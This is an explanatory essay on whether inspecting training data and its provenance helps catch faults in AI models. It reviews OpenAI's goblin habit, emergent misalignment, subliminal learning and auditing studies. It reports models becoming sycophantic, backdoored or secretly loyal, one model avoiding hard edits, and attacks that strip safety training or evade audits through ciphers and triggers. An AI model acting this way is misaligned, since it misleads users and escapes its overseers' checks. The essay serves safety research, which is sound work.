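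OpenAI then used Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. It found that one reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets, so OpenAI had been unintentionally rewarding the model for mentioning goblins.

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so it didn't explain why the words also appeared without it. The company therefore tracked how often they appeared during training with and without the prompt. As mentions rose under the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if goblin mentions had tripled from 1 in 100 Nerdy replies to 3 in 100, they would have gone from about 1 in 7,800 other replies to 1 in 2,600. Few users would have noticed a change that small in a single conversation.

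The model's own outputs then helped to sustain the habit, because OpenAI used some of them as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A reply that had earned a high reward partly because it mentioned a goblin could therefore train the next model to mention goblins more often. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

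OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it was never available with the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which includes a ban on mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

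People outside the company could measure the habit but only guess at its cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reproduces a chart of creature words across GPT models from Arena, a site where people compare models, and collects theories from social media. One commenter suspected that a couple of the people rating replies were very fond of goblins. Another wondered whether goblins gave the model a safe way to think about reward hacking. The first commenter was partly right, because a reward had favoured goblins, but nobody outside the company could have identified that reward, which was for one optional personality.

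OpenAI needed evidence from both the model's behaviour and its training to find the cause. Users and employees noticed the words, and an analysis of live conversations connected them with Nerdy. The company found the cause only after it went on to compare the reward scores. A process reviewer who had examined the Nerdy reward before release would have seen a sensible attempt to encourage playful language, and would have had little reason to object unless she had thought to check how it scored particular words.

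A test that compared the frequency of every word between versions, separately for each personality, could have found the problem earlier, without anyone having to choose "goblin" as a word to check. But a developer with just the test result could only have suppressed the words, as OpenAI did in Codex.

Provenance would have helped most with the cleanup. If each output is stored with the prompt and reward signal behind it, a developer that discovers a faulty reward can find every example that reward influenced. Some of these examples will contain no creature words, so a word filter would miss them, but they may have picked up other quirks of the same reward.

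### An update that makes the next fault spread

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, using two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned copies to mention goblins, be sycophantic, exploit coding tests or shorten their reasoning, each time under one of 15 system prompts. They tested each of the 120 resulting models under the other prompts as well. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, whereas habits learned under some of the others mostly appeared only under the prompt used in training.

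The researchers measured how far a prompt shifted a model's internal states from those it had without any special instructions. The larger the shift, the more the habit tended to stay confined to its prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They suggest that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt, so training that changes this character has effects everywhere.

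Another of their experiments shows how a release could pass every test and still cause trouble later. They first trained a model on ordinary web text to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would with no prompt. This step involved no bad behaviour. They then trained it to be sycophantic under the playful prompt. Without the first step, sycophancy was 26.0 percentage points more common under the playful prompt than under the others. With it, the gap was 5.6 points, because the sycophancy had spread to the other prompts. The first step had less effect on goblins, narrowing the gap from 61.9 to 51.3 points.

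If a company had shipped the first step as an update, no sycophancy test would have found a problem with it. The risk appears only with the next update, and an evaluator who knew the training history would have a reason to test that update with other prompts as well as the one used in training. The models in the experiment are far smaller than ChatGPT's, and OpenAI has not published the details that would show whether the same thing happened with the goblins.

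### Counting words and measuring judgement

OpenAI could count mentions of goblins in all of its traffic with little effort and hardly any errors. Someone had to decide which mentions of frogs were legitimate, but that was easy. Flattery is harder to count because a grader has to work out what an honest reply would have been. "This plan has potential" may be flattery or a fair assessment, depending on the plan.

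Grading errors hide slow growth. Suppose a model flatters in 2% of replies, and a grader catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. It flags

0.8 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.5%

of all replies. If the true rate rises by a tenth, to 2.2%, the grader flags 6.65%, an increase of only about 2%. After eight such releases the true rate has risen by 114%, but the flagged rate has risen by just 26%.

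Under a rule that allows a 10% rise in flagged replies, the company that compares each release with its predecessor would never notice the behaviour growing. The company that compares each release with the original would notice at the fourth release instead of the second, and with a worse grader it might not notice for years.

The grader can change too. Developers often use a language model as the grader, and when they replace it with a newer one, scores from different years may no longer be comparable. A grader trained on the same users' ratings might also score flattery as normal. To keep a fixed reference, a company therefore has to keep the old grader too, or rescore the old replies with the new one.

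### Several releases a day

Cursor has shortened the time between releases from months to hours. It first trained a model on live use with Tab, a tool that suggests code as people type and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor released new versions of Tab throughout the day and trained them on which suggestions users accepted or rejected. It said most other developers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and released a new model only every few months.

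The same approach with Composer produces a new version as often as every five hours, or up to 33 a week. If Composer's tests allowed an unwanted behaviour to become 10% more common with each release, it could be 23 times as common after one week. Cursor has announced no such rule, and adopting one would be foolish at that pace. Even an increase of 0.5% per release would double the rate in a month of continuous releases. To have an 80% chance of detecting one such increase, from 1% to 1.005%, a tester would need about 49 million conversations from each version.

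Strict checks on every release also raise false alarms. A check with a 5% false positive rate would flag a harmless release about every four days at Cursor's fastest pace. Someone would have to investigate each alarm or loosen the check.

According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor runs each new version on its test suites, including its own CursorBench, to make sure there are "no significant regressions". They describe the risk as a version that is worse than the previous one, which suggests that Cursor compares each version with the one before, although they don't give the thresholds. They also report that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and it responded 10.3% faster.

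Those measures might not have caught Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits. A model that makes only the easy edits could see a larger share of them kept, and a polite question would probably annoy users less than broken code. Jackson and colleagues warn that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Their post includes a chart of Composer's editing rate over time, which works as a comparison with a fixed reference because it shows the whole decline. But someone has to choose to plot the editing rate, and the chart shows a problem only after users have met it.

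When Cursor introduced Composer 2.5, it said it had improved how the model communicates and how much effort the model puts into a task, but acknowledged that existing benchmarks don't capture these qualities well. OpenAI's tests missed changes in how GPT-4o talked to people.

Fast releases make training data easier to trace, because almost all of the examples that Cursor trains on come from the version it is currently running. Jackson and colleagues say this is because training on an older version's data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. But each version then learns mainly from situations its predecessor created, so a habit like the goblins could be passed on several times in a day.

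The reward signal also covers a short period. Users usually respond to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. If its code works today but is hard to change next month, the user's complaint will come too late for the current cycle, and Cursor may have released more than a hundred further versions by then. Jackson and colleagues expect future models to work on longer tasks, with users checking in every few hours or less often and judging the whole result. That would make the feedback clearer, though a flaw in the whole result could still go unnoticed on the day the user accepts it.

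## Does inspecting training data reveal what a model will learn from it?

Anyone who knew that Cursor threw away Composer's invalid tool calls could have predicted what the model might learn. Most training data is much harder to make such predictions from. A reviewer can read every example, find nothing alarming, and still be wrong about the resulting model. She can also find a problem in the data without knowing how widely it will affect the model's behavior. If either happens often, a developer might do better to skip the review, train the model and test it.

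### Insecure code and broad misalignment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, an experiment first reported in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that didn't mention security, each paired with a reply containing only insecure code, with no comments or explanation. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time when given similar requests, as one would expect from the training data.

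The researchers then asked the model eight open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the team discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, illegal advice and praise for Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The rate was about 50% with GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

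A content inspector who knew about security would have rejected this dataset, but only because the code was bad. She would have expected the model to learn to write bad code. The researchers expected the same, and the result surprised them.

"Emergent Misalignment" reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code became broadly misaligned. One control experiment kept the same code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. The model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The paper's hypothesis is that a model learns from the assistant's apparent intent. In the original data, the assistant puts a security hole in the work of someone who trusted it, while in the control it does what the user asked. A program that scanned only the code for security holes would give both datasets the same score.

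Testers would easily detect a 20% failure rate if they asked the right kind of question. But the fine-tuned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so they could have passed a test suite made up of such requests.

Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mostly in models with more than 200 billion weights. Stopping the training early avoided most of it and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. Betley and colleagues had doubted that this would be a simple remedy, because in their 32-billion-weight Qwen model the coding skill kept improving as the misalignment grew. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the measured rates depend heavily on the small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds. It compared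 8 open models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. I would therefore not read much into the difference between 20% and 50%.

Betley and colleagues cite a team that had to make at least 75% of the training examples insecure before broad misalignment appeared, and ordinary usage data would rarely contain so much of a single fault. But Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on a mixture with only 20% insecure code, and it seemed harmless until they asked for answers as Python strings. 75% may therefore be the share at which the fault shows up in response to general questions, while smaller shares may produce a fault that appears only with a trigger.

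Most of the datasets in this research also came at least partly from language models. In the study that reported the 75% figure, training on wrong answers written by people made the model broadly misaligned but also often incoherent, which users would notice sooner.

### Owls in the numbers

A programmer can see a security hole in code, but neither people nor language models could find anything wrong with the data that Cloud, Le and colleagues used to train models in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Nature, April 2026).

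The researchers gave a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, a system prompt saying that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They asked it to continue sequences of numbers and collected 30,000 replies. A filter then removed every reply that broke a strict format, so the rest contained only digits, spaces and basic punctuation. This removed between 23% and 38% of the replies, depending on the teacher, and the researchers kept a random 10,000 of those left.

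The "student" was a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano without the system prompt. The team fine-tuned it on the 10,000 replies and asked for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. It picked owls 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The same thing happened with the other animals and trees the team tested. Students did not show this shift when their teacher had no system prompt or preferred a different animal. The researchers call this effect subliminal learning.

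"Subliminal Learning" also reports a version of the owl experiment with a harmful teacher, a GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Betley and colleagues' insecure code. The teacher continued number sequences, and this time the filter also removed any reply containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 or 187, the section of California's penal code on murder. The student, another GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining replies, gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of neutral questions. The rate was zero for the original GPT-4.1 and under 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

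In a more realistic version, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems. The filter discarded every wrong answer, along with any reasoning that GPT-4.1 scored below 78 out of 100 for alignment. The team chose that threshold so that even borderline examples looked benign to a human reader. About 8% of the student's answers were still misaligned, and some recommended murder or endorsed eliminating humanity.

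The filter removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's reasoning, but only 12% and 23% of the reasoning from the two well-behaved teachers. A developer that recorded its filter's rejection rate for each source would have had a reason to look at the misaligned teacher more closely, even though the examples that survived looked fine.

Researchers looked for traces of the traits in the filtered data. They read the most common outputs and asked a language model to classify the data, which it did no better than chance. They also put the examples into a model's prompt instead of training on them, and its preferences didn't change. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect, so much of the signal must be in their order.

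Traits passed reliably only between models that started out alike. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably affect Qwen2.5-7B, or vice versa. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, and an OpenAI developer has said they share initial weights. But a shared starting point isn't necessary. With small networks that recognise handwritten digits, Cloud and colleagues got a weaker effect by first training a student that started out different to imitate the teacher's starting behaviour. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, also cite research in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects, as usage data does.

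### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the result. Suppose that the teacher and student start with identical weights. The teacher takes one small training step, of size ε in the direction Δ_T, that reduces some loss, such as a measure of how rarely it picks owls. The student then takes one step, Δ_S, towards copying the teacher's outputs on inputs of any kind, such as number sequences.

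Let d(x) be the rate at which the teacher's step changes its output on an input x. If the student learns by minimising squared error, then for small ε

Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ 2ε × the average of |d(x)|².

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. At the start, the two models' outputs differ only because of the teacher's step, so a student that learns to match the teacher's outputs on numbers also moves partly in the direction that made the teacher prefer owls. Its loss on the owl measure then falls too, although it was trained only on numbers. The exception is a teacher whose step leaves its outputs on the student's training inputs unchanged, which the researchers expect to happen only by design.

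The theorem requires the same starting weights, a single small step by each model, and a student that copies the teacher's full outputs using squared error or cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. The experiments broke several of these conditions. The students took many steps and learned from sampled text that had been filtered, and the owl teacher was only given a prompt, so its weights hadn't changed. Subliminal learning appears to happen even under these conditions. But the theorem predicts only the direction of the student's change, so a developer can't use it to calculate how much of a trait the student will acquire.

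### What a record of the author adds

Someone inspecting the filtered numbers would find no sign of a problem, but a provenance reviewer could easily reject them if the log showed that all 10,000 sequences came from a model fine-tuned on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine "not just behaviour, but the origins of models and training data". In an earlier summary, *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), they wrote that filtering may be insufficient "even in principle". These experiments are the best support so far for reviewing provenance as well as testing, because a reviewer can see the risk in the data's origin but not in its content.

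These results don't show that testing fails. The owl preference was obvious when anyone asked about animals, and a tester who put 100 neutral questions to a model that misbehaves 10% of the time would have a 99.997% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. The tester might need to ask in the right format, since the published examples of misaligned answers came from questions that ended with instructions like those in the training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a finding that such traits can disappear when the system prompt in the test differs from the one used in training. This makes the traits less dangerous but also easier to miss.

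The traits were also simple, and Cloud and colleagues leave open which complex traits can be transmitted. Betley and colleagues showed that ordinary fine-tuning can produce a model that is misaligned only when a trigger is present. If a trait like that could pass through number sequences, people inspecting the data would miss it, and so would most people testing the model.

An authorship log also can't identify which trait a new model might inherit. If the developer already knows what was wrong with the old model, it can remove that model's data or test the new one for the same fault. Otherwise, it learns only that the new model may have inherited something. That is true of nearly every release trained on usage data, because the previous version usually wrote the replies, so the log rarely helps anyone choose between releases. The log is more useful in a cleanup like the one after the goblins,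 or when some of the data comes from an unusual model, such as an experimental one.

The log also has to cover whoever rated the replies. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an unbiased copy of Qwen 2.5 7B write five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy, told in its system prompt that it loved a certain animal, acted as judge. For each sequence, the researchers calculated how much more likely the judge was to write it with that system prompt than with a neutral one. They labelled the sequence with the highest score as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected, then trained the first copy on these labels.

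The trained model's preference for the judge's animal rose compared with a control, and fell when the researchers swapped the labels. In some cases a second round strengthened the effect. The effect was weak for pandas, and the experiment compared the judge's probabilities, whereas an AI judge would normally just pick the better reply. Still, the biased model hadn't written any of the training examples, so a log that recorded only who wrote each example would have shown nothing unusual.

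### Searching the data with a model

Reading the numbers doesn't reveal the teacher's preference for owls, but a computer search can. Hu and colleagues note that, in theory, no system prompt makes the teacher's data more probable than the one that produced it. A developer who found the most probable prompt would therefore have the teacher's instructions. Trying every possible prompt is infeasible, so their method, SALVE, approximates the search.

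SALVE starts with a "soft prompt", 128 lists of numbers that take the place of the system prompt's words. It adjusts these numbers until the model, whose weights stay fixed, predicts the training data as well as it can. It then asks the same model to repeat its system prompt in words. The model often gives a generic answer, so SALVE builds the text sentence by sentence, scoring each candidate by how well it helps the model predict the data and keeping the best four each time.

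SALVE, a search method for recovering the prompt behind a dataset, was tested on number sequences generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The best of the other search methods tested did so in 7, and most never did. SALVE also worked when the hidden-trait data was mixed with unrelated data, as long as the mixture still changed the student model. It also recovered the prompt used to select examples from real preference data, where the trait came only from the choice of which examples to keep.

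This weakens the argument that only the data's origin can give a warning. A developer could run such a search with the model it is about to train, which is the one most likely to pick up a trait from a closely related model. But most of the tests used small models, short prompts and a single strong preference, and the search was less reliable when the researchers had given the teacher its trait by altering its internal states. Someone also has to decide whether a recovered prompt describes a problem.

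Auditors can also look inside the trained student model. According to *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), an auditor who didn't know what trait to look for could almost perfectly detect a hidden preference for a particular word. But with the same method, the auditor could not detect, identify or block a behaviour carried in the body of the network.

A developer that knows about a trait may want to remove the examples that caused it. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that estimate each example's influence from how it would change the model's weights. They used three open models of 1 to 7 billion weights, with three favorite animals for each. For a Qwen model that had learned to love dogs, the 30% of examples that the best method ranked highest were enough to produce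 the full effect. The method worked much less well with elephants, and on the Olmo model its rankings of whole examples were close to useless for every animal except dogs. The researchers couldn't explain the differences. If the developer had recorded which model wrote each example, it could delete everything written by the model that passed on the trait, without ranking anything.

### Predicting behaviour before training

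Several teams have tried to forecast how a dataset will change a model without training on it. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) run the original model on every example in the dataset, record its internal state at the last token of each, and average these states into one "signature" per layer. They then ask the original model test questions, such as who its favourite leader is, while adding the signatures to its internal states. If the answers change, they forecast that training on the dataset would change them in the same way.

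The researchers multiply the signature by a strength between 0 and 8, choosing the strength that brings out the behaviour most while the answers still make sense. The results below are for Qwen3-14B. Teacher models wrote the datasets under prompts favouring each subject, and the researchers removed anything visibly related to that subject. The figures are percentages of answers that named the subject.

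| Subject | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were good. The forecast for Reagan got the direction right but predicted a mild preference instead of an obsession. The forecast for New York got the direction wrong, apparently because almost any fine-tuning destroyed the model's existing preference, which fell to 0.8% even after training on ordinary data. The method also has trouble forecasting a fall because it uses the strength that brings out the behaviour most.

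A keyword search and GPT-4o both found nothing in the same data, even though GPT-4o's prompt explained subliminal learning and what to look for. The method therefore detects something that these checks miss. For Qwen3-14B, it took about 450 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for the training. It also worked to some extent on Gemma-3-12b-it and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, though for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct it predicted a panda rate of 23.2% and the actual rate was 63.4%.

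The same study offers limited evidence that the quality of training data can be a poor guide to its effect on a model. Wang and colleagues measured how often Qwen3-14B gave unsafe replies to 200 attack prompts. The rate was 40.75% before training, 45.40% after training on insecure code and 47.85% after training on secure code. The last difference may be noise, but a reviewer who approved the secure code and rejected the insecure code would not have made the model any safer on this test.

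Developers can use persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, to examine training examples one at a time. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal states that corresponds to a character trait. Betley and colleagues report that adding or subtracting such vectors changes how much emergent misalignment a model shows. Weckbecker and colleagues describe screening data by ranking examples by how far they point along the vector. This takes less compute than estimating each example's influence on the weights, but it doesn't model the effect of training on the example. The developer also needs to choose a trait to screen for.

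Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, ran the largest test of such predictions. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, most of which they had written or added bad examples to, and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy, using 200 multiple-choice questions for each. Forecasters predicted whether a given dataset would make a given failure clearly more common in a given model. Their score was the probability that they ranked a case where this happened above one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

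Leading language models that read 100 of the training examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65, which is strong evidence that even a clever reader can't predict the outcome just by reading the data. A method that split up the task did better. One model explored the dataset and reported any corrupting patterns, and another rated how consistently and how broadly these would push a model towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined the ratings with how often each failure had appeared in earlier training runs and how prone the model already was to it. This method scored 0.80 on five models more capable than any it had learned from.

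The forecaster was right about 70% of the time on a balanced set of cases. In the real test set, a failure appeared in about 22% of cases. If the forecaster is 70% accurate on cases with and without a failure, then in every 100 cases it would catch about 15 of the 22 failures and raise about 23 false alarms. A developer could use it to decide which datasets to examine first, but not which to train on.

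Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to filter UltraChat, a public collection of chat data that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. The filtered data generally led to less misalignment on the multiple-choice questions, but in open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1 the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time.

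### What changes with usage data

In Chen and colleagues' method, the first model read 100 to 200 rows of a 1,000-row dataset. Real usage data is far larger. If the model read 200 rows out of a million, and a bad source had supplied one row in every thousand, it would have only an 18% chance of seeing any of that source's rows. Wang and colleagues' signature is an average, so a group that makes up 1% of the data contributes only 1% of the signature. Their datasets contained only biased examples, and they expect mixtures to be harder.

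Provenance records could help by letting the developer divide the data by source before inspecting it. A forecast of what a model will learn from the whole dataset would mix the effect of the 6,000 ratings from the 300 suspicious accounts with the effect of all the others. A separate forecast for those 6,000 ratings, compared with one for 6,000 ratings chosen at random, might show a difference. Nobody appears to have tried this, but it would require only existing methods and a log of where each rating came from.

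Privacy rules complicate keeping the log. A company that deletes account names before training can no longer see that the 300 accounts belong together, but replacing each name with a random code would preserve the grouping. The company can also record which model version wrote each reply, since that isn't personal information. If it has a language model rewrite conversations to remove personal details, that model becomes one of their authors, whereas deleting an address adds no new text. Weckbecker and colleagues cite research in which hidden traits passed through paraphrases.

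Conversation logs can mix human and model writing even without rewriting. A user may paste in an essay that another chatbot wrote, or code from a different company's assistant, and it will be labeled as the user's in the developer's log. If traits pass mainly between related models, text from a rival's chatbot is probably less of a concern than text from the developer's own. The experiments described here mostly trained models on text from a single model, so they provide little evidence of how much a trait would weaken if people had written half of each conversation.

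When an old model's conversations only supply a reward signal, the new model isn't trained on their text, so it can't pick up the old model's wording directly. An AI grader can influence the new model through its choices, as Magistrali and colleagues found. A developer that uses one would need to record which model did the grading and what instructions it had.

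## How much more do auditors find when they can see the training data?

Training data may give an auditor ideas about what to test, even if she can't predict what the model will learn from it. Researchers can measure how much this helps by counting the faults an auditor finds in the same models with and without the data.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of this kind. It studies services that let customers fine-tune a company's model on examples they upload. An attacker can use such a service to undo a model's safety training, even with examples that each look harmless. The researchers copied eight attacks from earlier work to produce eight harmful models, and fine-tuned five more models on benign data such as everyday instructions, protein sequences and texts in Kashmiri.

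The auditor was an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It could read training examples one at a time, question the fine-tuned model and the original side by side, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt how the benchmark presented those requests to the model, for example by adding a system prompt it had found in the data. Its other tools let it have another model read the whole dataset and report suspicious lines, or run Python code to encode and decode messages. Each audit ended with a risk score from 0 to 10.

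The researchers audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, for 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones. A developer using such scores has to choose a threshold for blocking a model. The table shows the percentage of harmful-model audits that reached the threshold when it was set to allow false alarms in 0%, 1% or 5% of benign-model audits.

| What the auditor could use | 0% false alarms | 1% | 5% |
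|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark only | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Questioning the models only | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Training data only | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Data and questioning | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| Data, questioning, standard benchmark | 1.9 | 35.6 | 58.8 |
| Data, questioning, adapted benchmark | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| Data, questioning, dataset summary | 41.9 | 43.7 | 51.1 |
| Data, questioning, adapted benchmark, summary | 0 | 4.2 | 59.5 |
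| All of these and Python | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

At a 1% false positive rate, the best detection rate with the training data was 56.2%, nearly three times the best rate without it (19.4%). At a 5% false positive rate, it was about twice as high with the data as without it. The researchers didn't test the benchmark and questioning together without the data, so part of the gain could come from having more ways to test. That part is probably small, because questioning alone caught almost nothing.

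### How the data and the tests work together

One of the harmful models answered dangerous requests only when they were written in a cipher. The auditor read three training examples, worked out the cipher and sent an encoded request for help making a bomb to both the original model and the fine-tuned one. The original didn't understand it, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same cipher. Without the data, the auditor would have had no reason to write in that cipher. The auditor also needed the model to check whether the training had worked.

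In another dataset, about half of the 12,000 coding examples contained the same unusual marker. The auditor suspected a trigger and ran the benchmark with and without it. In one such audit, the model gave harmful answers to 40% of the requests with the marker and 6% of those without it. The auditor learned what to test from the data, as the tester learned from the logs to add a blood disorder to her list, but no ordinary user would have typed this trigger.

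Auditors who saw only the training data still did better than the standard benchmark, because some datasets looked suspicious even though every example was harmless. One contained ten examples in which the assistant took on a new, perfectly obedient character, which gives an auditor good grounds for a high score without running the model.

### Why extra tools sometimes made things worse

Adding the dataset summary to the adapted benchmark cut detection at 1% false alarms from 47.7% to 4.2%, and adding Python raised it to 56.2%. Neither tool is likely to matter that much. With only 100 benign audits, a 1% rate allows a single false alarm, so one or two careless scores can decide the result. With all the tools, 90 of the 160 harmful audits scored 9 or 10, and so did one benign audit. If that benign audit had scored 8, detection with no false alarms would have been 56.2% instead of 6.2%. At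 5% false alarms, the last two rows of the table are almost identical, so that column is the better guide. The 160 harmful audits also cover only eight models, so they are weak evidence of how an auditor would do on others.

When the auditor could question the models as well as read the data, it did slightly worse than with the data alone, partly because it found faults in the benign models. Some of those faults were real. The model trained on Kashmiri texts tried to answer requests about bombs and poison when they were in Kashmiri, although its replies were mostly gibberish. The model trained on protein sequences analysed a protein's potential as a weapon after the original model had refused. The model trained on everyday instructions answered a request written in a simple letter-substitution code with a list of ways to destroy property, which the original had declined to give.

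Egler and colleagues concede that some of these high scores were justified, and that a strong enough auditor can get bad replies out of almost any model. They counted the alarms as false because nobody had intended harm. A developer checking a version trained on usage data would count them differently, because it also wants to find accidental damage. For that developer, the auditor's false positive rate may be lower than the rate in the table.

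Repeating the audit caught more harmful cases. The researchers had another agent read ten audits of the same model and then investigate the model itself. Using only the training data and questions to the model, this agent caught 49.4% of the harmful cases without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor. A single audit with those two tools cost about $1, and the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so a company could afford to run many audits of each model.

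### What reading the data missed

Three kinds of attack were much harder to find from the data alone. In one, ten harmful examples were mixed with 990 ordinary ones. The auditor saw one example per request and took about 24 turns in a typical audit. If it read 20 examples at random, it would have an 18% chance of seeing a harmful one. The summary tool solved this by reading every example, which is easy when there are only 1,000.

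The auditor had trouble with ciphers whose text looked ordinary. One of them hid each word of a message at the end of a line of verse, and the auditor found it harder to read and write than a cipher that only swapped letters.

The model trained on number sequences from a misaligned model, as in the subliminal learning experiments, was the hardest to catch. In one audit, it gave harmful answers to 4.3% of the benchmark requests, compared with 5.3% for the original model, so it appeared unchanged. When the auditor caught this model, it was often because the auditor mistook an instruction to reply with "just the numbers" for an attempt to get round safety training, and so made its requests in the format that brought out the harmful replies.

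A record of where the numbers came from would have given auditors a much better reason for suspicion. But in the setting Egler and colleagues studied, the attacker supplies the data and could lie about its source. A developer that trains on its own users' conversations writes the log itself, so it can at least trust the log's record of which model wrote each reply.

### Behaviour that needs two facts to find

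*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) studied models that secretly favour one person, but only when the user and the request meet certain conditions. When all the conditions were met, the models favoured that person about 70% of the time. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants, even when some of the conditions were met.

The researchers gave auditors five levels of prior knowledge. At the first, auditors knew only that models can have hidden aims. At the second, they knew that a model might be secretly loyal to someone. At the third, they also knew the conditions that triggered the behaviour, but not whom the model favoured. At the fourth, they knew whom it favoured but not the conditions, and at the fifth they knew both.

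At the three lowest levels, five techniques found nothing in any of the models. They included asking directly, writing the start of the model's reply for it, and letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own. Each technique produced only 30 replies per model and level, so finding nothing doesn't rule out a success rate of several per cent. At the fourth level, the highest success rate for any technique on any model was 17%, and most techniques did far worse.

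These figures count only successes that the researchers confirmed by hand. Across the whole study, an AI judge flagged 106 replies as revealing the loyalty, and 71 of them did. In some of the others, the model invented a secret because the question assumed one. A company that relied on the judge alone could have spent time investigating loyalties that didn't exist.

Petri, an automated auditing program from Anthropic that holds longer conversations with a model, did no better at the three lowest levels. At the highest level, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 70% of audits, depending on the model. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of audits before it was trained to be loyal, so even a tester who knew exactly what to look for could have flagged a model that had no such training.

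Lamerton and Roger point out that an auditor could try every plausible person under every plausible condition, but they think the cost would be prohibitive for even a moderately broad search. Trying 50 people under 50 conditions, with 20 audits of each combination, would take 50,000 audits. At Egler and colleagues' price of about a dollar each, a large developer could afford that. It would be harder to ensure that the lists included the right person and the right conditions.

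An auditor who finds a single planted example in the training data learns both facts at once. To test how easily an auditor could find one, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random conversations from each training set from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. They then checked how many of the conversations with the top rating were planted.

| Share of planted examples in the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, planted |
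|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Models trained on these diluted mixtures still showed the behaviour in 55% to 65% of the right conversations. The reader became less precise because it raised two false alarms in every sample while the number of planted examples fell. Each sample of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 planted examples on average, so the reader caught roughly a third to a half of them each time. With counts this small, one conversation more or less would change the percentages a lot.

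The planted conversations also contained openly harmful replies that a reader could notice. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more careful attacker could write examples that such a reader would not flag.

### Auditors who have only the model

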